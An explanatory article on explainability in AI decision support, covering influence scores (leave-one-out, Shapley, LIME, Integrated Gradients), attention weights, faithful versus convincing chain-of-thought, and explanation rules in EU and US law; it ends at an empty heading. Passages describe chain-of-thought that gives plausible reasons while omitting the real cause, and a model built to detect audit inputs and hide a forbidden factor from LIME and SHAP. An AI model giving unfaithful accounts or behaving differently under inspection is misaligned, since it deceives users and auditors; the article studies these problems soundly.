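# Explainability features in decision-support AI: influential inputs, plausibility scores and displayed reasoning

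## What decision-support systems show about their answers

A decision-support system is software that helps a person make a decision but leaves the decision to them. Doctors use such systems to choose tests, and lenders use them to assess loan applications. Many current systems use a machine-learning model, which developers have fitted to a large number of past cases or texts, to turn the details of a new case into a recommendation. The model's calculation can involve billions of numbers, and nobody can simply read the reason for a recommendation from them. Developers therefore often mark the parts of the input that drove the recommendation, attach a score for how plausible it is, or show the intermediate reasoning as text or a diagram.

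Since a person makes the decision, a display is useful only if it helps that person accept, check or reject the advice. In *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, the computer scientist Tim Miller (2023) makes this a criterion of good decision support, asking that a tool help people understand how and why it works, and when it fails. He also points out that the user has two judgements to make. A doctor has to decide what is wrong with the patient and whether to believe the tool's output. The candidate explanations are diseases for the first judgement, and the inputs and computations that could have produced the output for the second. A display can easily provide evidence for one judgement while appearing to provide it for the other.

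### A hospital case

The following case is invented. A hospital assistant, which runs on a language model, receives a family doctor's referral letter and a set of blood results for a 61-year-old patient. It recommends an urgent CT scan of the abdomen. On the screen, two findings appear in yellow: the sentence in the letter about losing 8 kg without trying, and a low haemoglobin value in the blood results. Beside the recommendation stands "plausibility 0.8". Below it are five steps:

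1. The patient is 61 and has lost 8 kg without trying.
2. The blood results show anaemia.
3. Weight loss together with anaemia at this age can point to a bowel tumour.
4. The letter gives no other explanation for either finding.
5. An urgent scan is therefore appropriate.

A hospital doctor reads all this and orders the scan, or doesn't.

The yellow marks seem to show which parts of the record led to the recommendation. Marks like these are usually based on influence scores, which measure how much each part of the input contributed to the output under a stated method. (The research literature calls this feature attribution.) The 0.8 seems to show how likely the recommendation is to be right, and the five steps seem to show how the system got from the record to the recommendation.

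When a system recommends a scan and highlights the patient's weight loss in yellow, the doctor may take this to mean that the weight loss is medically important, but the highlighting method measured only its effect on the model's output. A displayed score of 0.8 could be the chance that the scan finds a disease, that a specialist would order the same scan, or that the model would give the same answer if run again. Checking whether the score matches any real frequency (its calibration) requires outcome data. The displayed steps could be a record of what produced the recommendation or merely text that a doctor would find reasonable, and the doctor can't tell which from the screen.

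### How the text and the marks come about

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given all the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software picks one, often at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the slightly longer text. For an input *x* and an output of *n* tokens *y*₁ … *y*ₙ, the probability of the whole output is the product of the single choices:

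P(*y*₁ … *y*ₙ | *x*) = P(*y*₁ | *x*) × P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × … × P(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₙ₋₁)

In the hospital case, *x* contains the letter and the blood results. At step 5, the model also works from its own steps 1 to 4.

A chain of thought is the intermediate text that a language model writes before its final answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, illustrate it with a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. Asked for the perimeter, a model typically writes that it needs the third side, works out √(25 + 144) = 13, and then adds the three sides to get 30 cm. Users can get such text by asking for it ("think step by step"), and developers can train models to produce it. It often improves the answers because it breaks a problem into smaller ones. Displayed reasoning may be the raw text, a summary, or a diagram of several lines of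 reasoning that the system explored (as in the search method tree of thoughts).

The model uses earlier tokens to generate later ones, so the written steps can affect the answer. But nothing in this procedure ensures that they describe the model's calculation. The sentence about weight loss and anaemia is itself an output of that calculation, and it appears because it was a likely continuation of the text before it.

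The yellow marks usually come from a separate procedure that examines the model after it has answered and estimates which inputs mattered. This is called a "post hoc" explanation. The alternative is a model that is readable by design. If the hospital used a points sheet instead of the language model, the sheet might give two points for unexplained weight loss, two for anaemia and one for age over 60, and recommend an urgent scan at four points or more. This patient would score five. The calculation would itself be the explanation, and the doctor could check it by redoing the sum.

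An explanation that is readable by design is not necessarily safe to believe. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a paper on models that process language, warns that "readable by design" is a claim someone has to verify like any other. Its example is attention, the set of weights by which a language network controls how much each token draws on the others. Some researchers treated those weights as a built-in explanation, and later studies cast doubt on that. A chain of thought can mislead people in the same way. It resembles the points sheet because it comes before the answer and anyone can read it, but no doctor could recompute the model's output from the five steps.

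### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish two properties that people conflate when they call an explanation good. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects the process that produced the model's output. Plausibility, as the paper and much of the literature use the word, is how convincing the explanation is to people. This is confusing because "plausibility" is also a common label for a score on the output itself, such as the hospital's 0.8. An assistant could give a very convincing explanation for a diagnosis with a very low plausibility score. "Convincingness" is a clearer name for the property of explanations, and using it reserves "plausibility" for the scores.

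An explanation can be convincing without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe systems in which an extra component, trained on justifications that people wrote, writes a justification for the model's decision. The component learns what good justifications sound like, but its text may have no connection with what the model did.

An explanation can also be faithful but look implausible. Suppose that in past records letters from one clinic nearly always led to an urgent scan, that the assistant's model learned this pattern, and that the clinic's name tipped the recommendation. A display that highlighted the letterhead would be faithful, but it would look absurd to the doctor. It would also be the most valuable thing on the screen, because it would reveal that the recommendation had no medical basis. Barez and colleagues describe a more worrying case in medical diagnosis, where a chain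 of thought gives plausible reasons for a recommendation and omits the spurious correlation behind it.

A doctor reading the explanation for a model's answer about a scan can judge whether it makes medical sense, but not whether it is faithful, meaning that it accurately describes how the model reached the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, because if they already understood the model they would not need the explanation.

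Measuring whether doctors decide better with the display doesn't establish whether it reflects the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg show why with a thought experiment about a system that highlights random content words in its input when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users will soon do better with the highlights than without them, because sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers. But none of the highlights reflects what drove the output. They are in effect a plausibility score presented as an explanation, which is helpful but would badly mislead anyone who used it to find out why the model answered as it did. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. They suggest that in such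 a case a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind.

An explanation can still be worth showing if it isn't perfectly faithful. Any explanation short enough to read leaves out most of the calculation, so it will differ from what the model did on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that researchers should stop looking for single counter-examples and instead measure the degree of faithfulness for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. Such measurements might show that the hospital's yellow marks are accurate enough on short letters but very inaccurate on ten-page ones.

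Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a faithful chain of thought. The steps must make a difference to the answer. The answer must depend on those steps and not on an undisclosed factor. The text must disclose every critical cause, though not every internal computation. And the reasoning must be sound by the standards of its field. The last condition fits badly with the others. They grant that soundness is not strictly required, because a model can reason incorrectly, but then count all four conditions as jointly necessary. A chain of thought that accurately records bad reasoning is still faithful, and a doctor looking for errors would want to see it.

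Many researchers assume, without checking, that a model's chain of thought is a true account of its computation. Barez and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought, dating from April 2024 to June 2025, and found that about 22% rested a central claim on this assumption. Of the 35 medical papers, 14 did so, which is a higher share but comes from a small sample.

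### Why systems carry these displays

The most obvious reason to show how a system reached its answer is to help users check for errors. In *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) gave 16 senior British officials fictitious outputs from an AI classifier during a simulated election-security crisis. The officials were all uncomfortable with outputs that nobody could interpret, and they asked for corroboration they could follow. Another reason is contestability, the ability of people affected by a decision to dispute it. The ICO, Britain's data-protection regulator, observes in *What goes into an explanation?* that people who know the reasoning behind a decision can judge whether it is flawed and build a coherent argument against it. This also applies when a human decides with AI help, and the organisation then has to make clear how and why that person reached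 their judgement. To contest a decision, people need faithful reasons more than convincing ones, because someone given the wrong reason will spend the appeal refuting it.

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for deployers, the organisations using them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires human oversight by people who can interpret the output, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and override it. Neither article applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), an amending law, moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III of the Act, such as employment and access to essential services, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I. The hospital assistant would most likely count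 as a medical device, so the later date would apply to it.

Under *Article 86* of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, a person subject to a decision based on the output of an Annex III system can demand that the deployer provide "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, and only where other EU law does not already provide it. The article does not prescribe a technique for producing the explanations. The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), wants them to be good enough for people to use in challenging a decision.

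The right to an explanation in Article 86 is not among the postponed sections of the AI Act, which became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so it is uncertain whether anyone can use the right before then.

Under American credit law, a lender who refuses an application must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving the complete application, and must disclose either the principal reasons or the applicant's right to them. *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official commentary of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), says that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the age of the applicant's car lowered the score, the lender has to say so, even if the applicant can't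 see how it relates to creditworthiness. This rule, which predates language models, requires reasons to be faithful even when that makes them less convincing. If the CFPB's sample form doesn't list the real reason, the lender can't tick the closest one instead.

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the CFPB told lenders using AI or other complex models that they could not rely on the checklist when it failed to give the specific reasons. It withdrew that circular on 12 May 2025, along with an earlier one on complex algorithms, as the law firm Morgan Lewis records in its *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*. The duty to give specific reasons remains. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, by the law firm Cooley, lists the three main changes in a rule that amended the credit regulation from 21 July 2026, and none of them concerns the notices.

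The commentary leaves open how to find the principal reasons for a refusal in a scoring system. The CFPB accepts a method that picks the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed. It also accepts using the average of all applicants instead. The two methods can give different reasons for the same refusal.

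## Scoring how much each input moved a prediction

The CFPB's two methods can disagree because each compares the refused applicant with a different group. Every influence score depends on such a comparison. To work out how much a low haemoglobin value raised a predicted risk, someone has to decide what the prediction would have been without it, and a model that expects a haemoglobin value can't run without one.

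The arithmetic is easiest for a model that takes a fixed list of inputs and returns one number, such as a patient's risk of a disease or an applicant's risk of default. Generated text is harder because each generated token becomes an input for the next. Suppose a medical risk model has two inputs, a blood marker and a symptom. It returns a risk of 0.10 for a patient with neither finding, 0.30 for one with only the marker, 0.20 for one with only the symptom, and 0.80 for one with both. A doctor wants to know how much each finding contributed to the 0.80 for a patient who has both.

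### Leave-one-out and Shapley values

The simplest method, leave-one-out ablation, is to remove one input, run the model again and subtract the new prediction from the original. Without the marker, the predicted risk falls from 0.80 to 0.20, so the marker's score is 0.60. Without the symptom, it falls from 0.80 to 0.30, so the symptom's score is 0.50. The scores add up to 1.10, although the predicted risk is only 0.70 higher than for a patient with neither finding.

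The excess arises because the findings reinforce each other. Alone they add 0.20 and 0.10, and a further 0.40 appears only when both are present. Leave-one-out counts that 0.40 twice, once for each finding. When two findings duplicate each other, it undercounts their effect. If the model gave 0.80 for either finding alone and also for both, removing one would change nothing, so both would score zero even though together they had raised the risk by 0.70.

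Shapley values, which come from a 1953 game theory paper on dividing the proceeds of cooperation, avoid both problems. The calculation starts with neither finding, adds them one at a time, and measures how much the prediction changes at each step. If the marker comes first, it adds 0.20 and the symptom then adds 0.50. If the symptom comes first, it adds 0.10 and the marker then adds 0.60. Averaging over the two orders gives the marker 0.40 and the symptom 0.30, which sum to 0.70. The duplicate findings would each get 0.35.

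For *n* inputs, the score of input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs other than *i*, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S are present. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before *i*.

The leave-one-out scores are the right ones for a doctor who doubts a finding. If the laboratory may have mixed up two blood samples, the doctor needs to know that the model would give a risk of 0.20 without the marker, and the marker's score of 0.60 is the drop from 0.80 to 0.20. The Shapley scores suit a bar chart that accounts for the whole rise from 0.10 to 0.80. They would mislead the doctor with the doubtful sample, because subtracting the marker's 0.40 from 0.80 leaves 0.40, a risk that this model gives for no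 combination of findings.

Neither pair measures the effect of treatment. A drug that lowered the marker would lower the model's output whether or not it affected the disease. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of scoring methods, lists confusing influence scores with causal effects as a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes fields.

Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), and most software that reports Shapley values for predictions is a version of it. SHAP starts from a base value, the average prediction when no inputs are known, and gives each input a score. The scores add up to the difference between the base value and the actual prediction. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain a prediction as a base value plus one score per input, only Shapley values satisfy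 three conditions. The base value and scores must add up to the prediction, an absent input must score zero, and an input's score must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every combination of other inputs.

The proof is sound, but it establishes less than users tend to assume. It doesn't specify how to compute v(S), the output with some inputs absent, and most of the problems with SHAP come from that omission. Exact scores also take a lot of computation. Twenty inputs have just over a million combinations, so software usually estimates the scores from a sample of them.

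### LIME: a simple model fitted near one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, took a different route with a method called LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME makes many altered copies of the case by removing random parts of it, and runs the model on each copy. It gives each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original. Then it fits a simple formula, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, to the model's answers. This formula is a surrogate model, and its coefficients are the influence scores. If *f* is the original model, *g* the surrogate and π(z) the weight of copy *z*, the fitting step minimises

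Σ π(z) × [ f(z) − g(z) ]²

with a cap on how many inputs *g* may use.

With two findings there are only four possible copies, so the fit is easy to follow. Let each removed finding halve a copy's weight:

| Findings present | Model's risk | Weight | Surrogate's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.80 | 1 | 0.76 |
| Marker only | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.39 |
| Symptom only | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.29 |
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.25 | −0.08 |

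The best-fitting surrogate adds 0.47 for the marker and 0.37 for the symptom. Its estimates of all four risks are somewhat wrong, and one is negative, because a plain sum has no term for two findings that reinforce each other. The scores also depend on the weights. If all four copies have equal weight, the scores become 0.40 and 0.30, the same as the Shapley values. If the copy with neither finding has almost no weight, they approach 0.60 and 0.50, the leave-one-out pair. Somebody chooses how fast the weights fall with distance, and a user can't see that choice in the finished chart.

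Lundberg and Lee found the weights that make LIME's fitting step return Shapley values for any number of inputs. They give infinite weight to the copy with every input present and the copy with every input absent, which forces the surrogate to match the model exactly on those two copies. The resulting method, Kernel SHAP, is the form of SHAP that works on any model.

LIME can find faults in a classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to one that sorted newsgroup messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The classifier was 94% accurate on messages not used in training. The words with the highest scores included "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism group. The classifier had learned a quirk of its data that could not be detected from its accuracy alone.

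Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that no weighted sum will imitate the model well if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the case. Software can measure how badly the surrogate fits, and it seems that a decision-support screen should at least show this to the user. The random choice of copies also introduces error, since a different sample gives somewhat different scores. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats this as uncertainty in the explanation, separate from any uncertainty in the prediction.

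### Integrated Gradients

Neural networks allow a faster method because software can compute the gradient, which measures how steeply the output changes when each input changes by a tiny amount. But the gradient at the patient's own values is a poor influence score. If a model's predicted risk rises steadily as a marker goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, the gradient is zero for a patient with a marker of 2. The marker would then score zero, even though it caused the entire rise in predicted risk.

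Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, fix this by adding up gradients along a path. The analyst picks a baseline *x′*, a neutral input such as a black image, and moves in a straight line from there to the actual input *x*. The Integrated Gradients score of input *i* is its total change multiplied by the average gradient along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

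For the flat-topped model with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying that by the marker's total change of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the whole rise in the model's output. The scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, computing the integral takes 20 to 300 gradient computations.

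Applying Integrated Gradients to the two findings requires a model that also accepts values between absent and present. If the risk is 0.10 + 0.20*m* + 0.10*s* + 0.40*ms*, where *m* and *s* run from 0 to 1, the scores are 0.40 for *m* and 0.30 for *s*, again matching the Shapley values. The two methods don't always agree, however. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of 0 for both and actual values of 1 and 3. Integrated Gradients assigns the whole change to the input with the value 1, because it is the smaller one all along the path, while Shapley values split the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result over the other seems "somewhat subjective".

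They nevertheless argued that Integrated Gradients was the natural choice among methods of its type. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and gives four new sets of conditions that single out the method. Such a proof helps a hospital or a lender only if the conditions match what its users want to know.

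### Attention weights are a poor substitute

Attention weights are convenient because the network already computes one for every word, and they display well as a heat map. In a well-known 2019 exchange, researchers debated whether these weights measure influence.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained recurrent networks (which read a text word by word) on several tasks, including telling acute from chronic anaemia in hospital discharge summaries. They compared attention's ranking of the words with the rankings from gradients and from leave-one-out, which should be similar if attention showed what mattered. On a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation, agreement with the two rankings was between 0.42 and 0.44 for the anaemia model, and between 0.05 and 0.14 for a model that separated hockey messages from baseball messages.

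Jain and Wallace then kept the trained network fixed and searched for different attention weights that would leave its output unchanged. For a negative film review, the original weights emphasized the word "waste" and an alternative set emphasized "was", but the prediction was the same to two decimal places. A reader of the first heat map would have concluded that "waste" determined the prediction.

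Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that this search proves little, because a trained component produces the weights, and replacing them by hand, separately for each text, breaks the connection that made them meaningful. They also argued that attention may provide one of several possible explanations. To show that the learned weights carry information, they gave them to a simpler network that sees each word in isolation. In spotting diabetes in discharge summaries, that network's F1 score (a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect) was 0.75 with the learned weights and 0.40 with equal weights for all words. On anaemia, however, weights they had trained to differ from the learned ones did just as well.

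But Wiegreffe and Pinter found the weak correlations convincing, and these count against displaying attention weights to users. In a recurrent network, each word's internal representation already contains information from the surrounding words before attention is applied, so a high attention weight on the word "weight" may reflect the words "no loss of" before it. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) reviews the debate and points to methods designed to score inputs as the more obvious choice. Large language models use a newer design, the transformer, which has many layers of attention. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) observes that the weights in transformers also affect the output only indirectly. That study feeds attention weights into a Shapley calculation, which is more defensible than colouring words by the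 raw weights.

### What it means for an input to be absent

In the worked example, each finding was either present or absent. Most inputs, such as age and haemoglobin, always have a value, so the software has to substitute another value to score them, and the scores depend on which value it uses.

The two methods in the credit commentary can give different main reasons for refusing the same applicant under the same scoring system. Suppose a refused applicant has 20 points for income and 30 for payment history. People who only just passed average 35 and 40, so the applicant falls 15 points short on income and 10 on payment history, and income is the main reason. All applicants together average 30 and 45, so compared with them the applicant falls 10 and 15 points short, and payment history is the main reason. For a model that just adds up independent inputs, SHAP scores are exactly these distances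 from the average, so the choice of comparison group can reverse their order too.

Integrated Gradients has a more severe version of this problem because its formula multiplies by each input's distance from the baseline. Any input that equals its baseline value scores zero, regardless of how the model uses it. If the baseline is a black image, black pixels always score zero, even on a scan where the dark region is the finding.

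Inputs that rise and fall together cause a different difficulty. Haemoglobin and haematocrit (the share of the blood's volume that red cells take up) are usually both low or both normal. Suppose that in one hospital's records they are always both low or both normal, that half the patients have low values, and that the model uses only haemoglobin. It predicts a risk of 0.50 when haemoglobin is low and 0.10 when it is normal, so its average prediction is 0.30. What score should each input get for a patient with two low values?

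One approach fills in an absent input with values from randomly chosen patients. Haemoglobin then scores 0.20 and haematocrit zero, which correctly reflects the inputs the model uses. But the software has to run the model on made-up patients with a low haematocrit and a normal haemoglobin, a combination that doesn't occur in the records. The other approach uses only patients who match on the inputs still present. Haemoglobin can then be inferred from haematocrit, so each input scores 0.10, although the model uses only haemoglobin. Sarpong and Commey note that the two approaches agree only when the inputs are independent. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by the matching approach, then suggest assuming independence to make it computable, which turns it into the random approach.

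The random version better suits a lender who has to give the real reasons for a refusal, because the matching version can assign influence to a factor that the model never used. However, the random version's score depends partly on the model's output for impossible applicants, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years in the same job. The training data contains no such people, so that output may be nonsense.

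A dishonest developer can also exploit impossible cases to hide how a model works. LIME and SHAP explain a model by running it on altered cases. If those cases look different from real ones, the developer can build a model that detects the difference and uses a forbidden factor, such as race, only for real people. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) demonstrated in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that both methods are vulnerable to this type of attack. A regulator who audits a lender's model through SHAP scores alone is therefore trusting the lender not to have built such a model.

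Correlated inputs also make rankings unstable. When two inputs carry nearly the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies on the first, and another run an equally accurate model that relies on the second. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved, with a computer checking the formal steps, that no ranking of such inputs can be at once faithful to the model, stable and complete (deciding every pair). For a pair of collinear inputs (ones that move in lockstep), the order is as random as a coin flip. They propose averaging SHAP scores over many trained models. This gives steadier scores, but a patient or applicant has dealt with one particular model and may be owed an explanation of that one.

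### Disagreement between methods

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 21 had often seen two methods disagree about the same prediction. One recalled two explanations that differed on whether bankruptcy counted towards or against a loan refusal.

The team then compared six methods, among them LIME, Kernel SHAP and Integrated Gradients, on four datasets. For a neural network that predicted whether defendants were at high risk of reoffending from seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in partly opposite order. Disagreement was generally stronger on a German credit dataset with 20 inputs. It was worst on news articles, where each word is an input and most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of their 11 top words in the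 same positions. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely (a rank correlation of 0.90) when they scored whole patches, but the correlation between Integrated Gradients and another gradient method, both scoring single pixels, was practically zero.

Disagreement alone doesn't show that any of these methods is faulty. Leave-one-out and Shapley values disagree about the blood marker because they measure different things, and both are correct. This is Sarpong and Commey's central point, and they propose a ten-item checklist so that anyone who publishes influence scores also states the assumptions behind them. But users don't choose a method according to the question they want answered. When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations, 86% of the responses about how to resolve the conflict either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method,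 or amounted to not knowing. A doctor looking at yellow marks on a screen has even less information, because the screen shows one method's output and doesn't indicate that another would have marked something else.

### Testing whether the scores follow the model

Some methods fail a more basic test. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer. This erases what a classifier has learned, so a heat map of what drives its output should look completely different from the original. Maps from plain gradients did change, as did maps from GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer of the network. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, stayed nearly the same however many layers the researchers randomized. They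 resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in an image without using the classifier.

Integrated Gradients fell in between. After randomisation, the signs of its scores were unrelated to the original ones, but the outline of the bird in the photograph was still visible. The formula multiplies by the input, so the input's shape remains visible regardless of the gradients. A person looking at the map could easily mistake it for a sensible explanation.

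In another test, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network to memorise randomly shuffled labels for its training images. The medical equivalent would be a model trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If its heat maps look like those of a properly trained model, they can't reveal anything about how scans relate to diagnoses.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results of the weight test depend on the images used. Guided Backpropagation also passed when the pictures were built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label. Failing the test is therefore weaker grounds for rejecting a method than it first seemed. The warning against judging a map by eye still holds, because the maps that misled people in the original experiment looked reasonable.

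Deletion and insertion tests come closer to measuring faithfulness. In a deletion test, the software removes inputs in order of their scores, highest first, and records how fast the output falls. In an insertion test, it starts from an empty case, adds inputs in the same order, and records how fast the output rises. A good ranking should produce a steep change in both tests. For the patient with two findings, deleting the marker first takes the risk from 0.80 to 0.20 and then 0.10, while deleting the symptom first takes it to 0.30 and then 0.10. The risk falls faster when the marker is deleted first, so the marker should rank highest, as it does under every method tried on this patient.

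The tests also check only the order of the scores, so in that example scores of 0.60 and 0.50, 0.40 and 0.30, or 0.90 and 0.01 would all get identical results. The larger weakness is again that the tests rely on altered cases. Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out that an image with its top pixels changed may look like nothing in the training data, and the output may drop for that reason alone. A steep fall therefore doesn't prove that the scores found the important pixels. The researchers turned to axioms because they could think of no empirical test that separated a bad explanation from a misbehaving model or from side effects of the alteration.

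One response is to retrain the model on data with the top-scored inputs removed, so that it has been trained on cases with gaps. This test, known as "remove and retrain", requires access to the model and its training, which an outside user rarely has. It also produces a new model. A drop in the new model's accuracy shows that the removed inputs were informative, but the old model may not have used them.

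Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, found that scores can do well on the completeness axiom and badly on tests that alter the input, or the reverse. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP scores for 116 internal features of a language model with the effects of adjusting those features directly. The size of a feature's score was only weakly related to the size of its effect, with correlations of 0.26 and 0.28 in the two set-ups. The scores had no significant relation to whether a feature pushed the output up or down. In the simpler set-up, the plain weights of a linear classifier predicted the direction better, with a correlation of 0.41. A method with strong mathematical guarantees can therefore still be a poor guide to what happens when somebody intervenes. The numbers don't carry over to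 a hospital display, because these were features inside a network rather than lines in a patient's record.

### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau and colleagues gave a mathematical reason for that gap in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). They proved that a large family of methods can do no better than guessing at some of the tasks people most want them for.

The theorem needs three assumptions. The scores must be complete, meaning they add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline prediction. They must also be linear, so that if one model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties, which people usually consider strengths. Finally, the model must come from a moderately rich class whose members can bend often enough between the baseline and the case, as neural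 networks easily can.

Suppose someone wants to use a score to tell how the model behaves near the case, for example whether a slightly higher marker would raise the predicted risk. They need a rule such as "if the score is above 0.3, conclude that it would". Bilodeau and colleagues showed that in the worst case no such rule does better than guessing at random. If it correctly flags some percentage of the models in which the predicted risk would rise, it wrongly flags at least the same percentage of the models in which it wouldn't.

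The reason is easy to see in a model with a single input. Suppose the risk is 0.10 at the baseline value and 0.80 at the patient's value. Completeness then fixes the score at 0.70, whatever the model does in between. At the patient's value, the risk might still be rising, might have levelled off long before, or might be falling from a peak of 0.90. The score is the same in all three cases, but a small increase in the input would raise the risk in the first, leave it unchanged in the second and lower it in the third. With more inputs, there are more ways to change the model near the patient and adjust it elsewhere so that the scores stay the same.

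This worst-case result shows that the scores mislead for some models, but not how common such models are among those that hospitals and banks use. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) separately proves that one score per input also fails on very simple functions if they have even one group of correlated inputs. It suggests scoring groups of inputs. For the patient with two findings, that could mean reporting 0.20 for the marker, 0.10 for the symptom and 0.40 for having both. A doctor could reconstruct all four of the model's predictions from these three numbers.

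Scores still have several uses despite the theorems. In a linear model, each input has the same effect everywhere, so its score shows what changing it would do. For extremely small changes, the plain gradient shows this too, because it measures the rate at which the prediction changes with each input. Methods that satisfy completeness can still be used to divide the difference between two predictions among the inputs.

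For most other purposes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what one wants to know and then querying the model directly, many times if necessary. If a refused applicant asks whether paying off a loan would have helped, the lender can answer without a SHAP chart by changing the debt figure, keeping the rest of the application realistic, and running the model again. Leave-one-out is the crudest form of such a query. Its scores don't add up the way SHAP's do, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

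## Tracing generated text back to the documents it used

Changing an input and running the model again also works for generated text, but deciding what to compare is harder. When the hospital assistant writes "scan" in step 5, its input already includes the four steps it has written, so any method that scores the whole input will attribute some of the influence to those steps.

### Five choices behind a score

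Nguyen argues that an influence score for generated text has no fixed meaning until someone has made five choices, which together form an "Attribution Contract":

- the quantity that the scores explain, such as the probability of a token or the logarithm of that probability
- what stays fixed while the software varies the rest
- the stretch of output in question, from a single token to the whole answer
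- the way the model generates text, since some models refine a whole passage at once instead of writing from left to right
- the parts of the input that can receive a score

Suppose a model translates "The dog is black" into French as "Le chien est noir", and a scoring method assigns credit for the word "noir" to the words before it. If the model's own words can receive scores, much of the credit goes to "Le chien est", which helps determine what kind of word comes next. If those words stay in place but can't receive scores, the credit goes to "black". Neither set of scores is wrong, even though the model, the output and the scoring method are the same in both cases.

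Nguyen measured the size of this effect by applying Integrated Gradients to a small language model's answers to 120 short factual questions. On average, the model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the total score, the question 25%, the developer's standing instructions 10%, and formatting tokens, which have hardly any content, 36%. The answers were at most 16 tokens long, so the shares could be very different for a page of reasoning, where the model's own text makes up far more of the input.

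Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for the mistake of concluding from such a map that the prompt hardly mattered. Suppose the hospital assistant summarises the letter and mentions a family history of bowel cancer that the patient doesn't have. The map for "cancer" has its highest scores on the words just before it, so a developer decides that the model produced the claim from its own text and starts adjusting how it generates. If scores were restricted to the letter, the highest might fall on a sentence about a friend's diagnosis that the model had misread, which is a different fault and needs a different remedy.

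Choices that look purely technical also affect the results. When Nguyen scored the same tokens by their probability and by the logarithm of that probability, the two rankings of the prompt's tokens had a correlation of only 0.47. Integrated Gradients also lost its guarantee that the scores add up to the change they should explain, because the model sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, and that choice can change abruptly along the path from baseline to input. Even with 200 steps along the path, the median error was 47% of the change to be explained, and it fell to 17% when Nguyen kept the choice of sub-networks fixed.

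### ContextCite: dropping sentences at random

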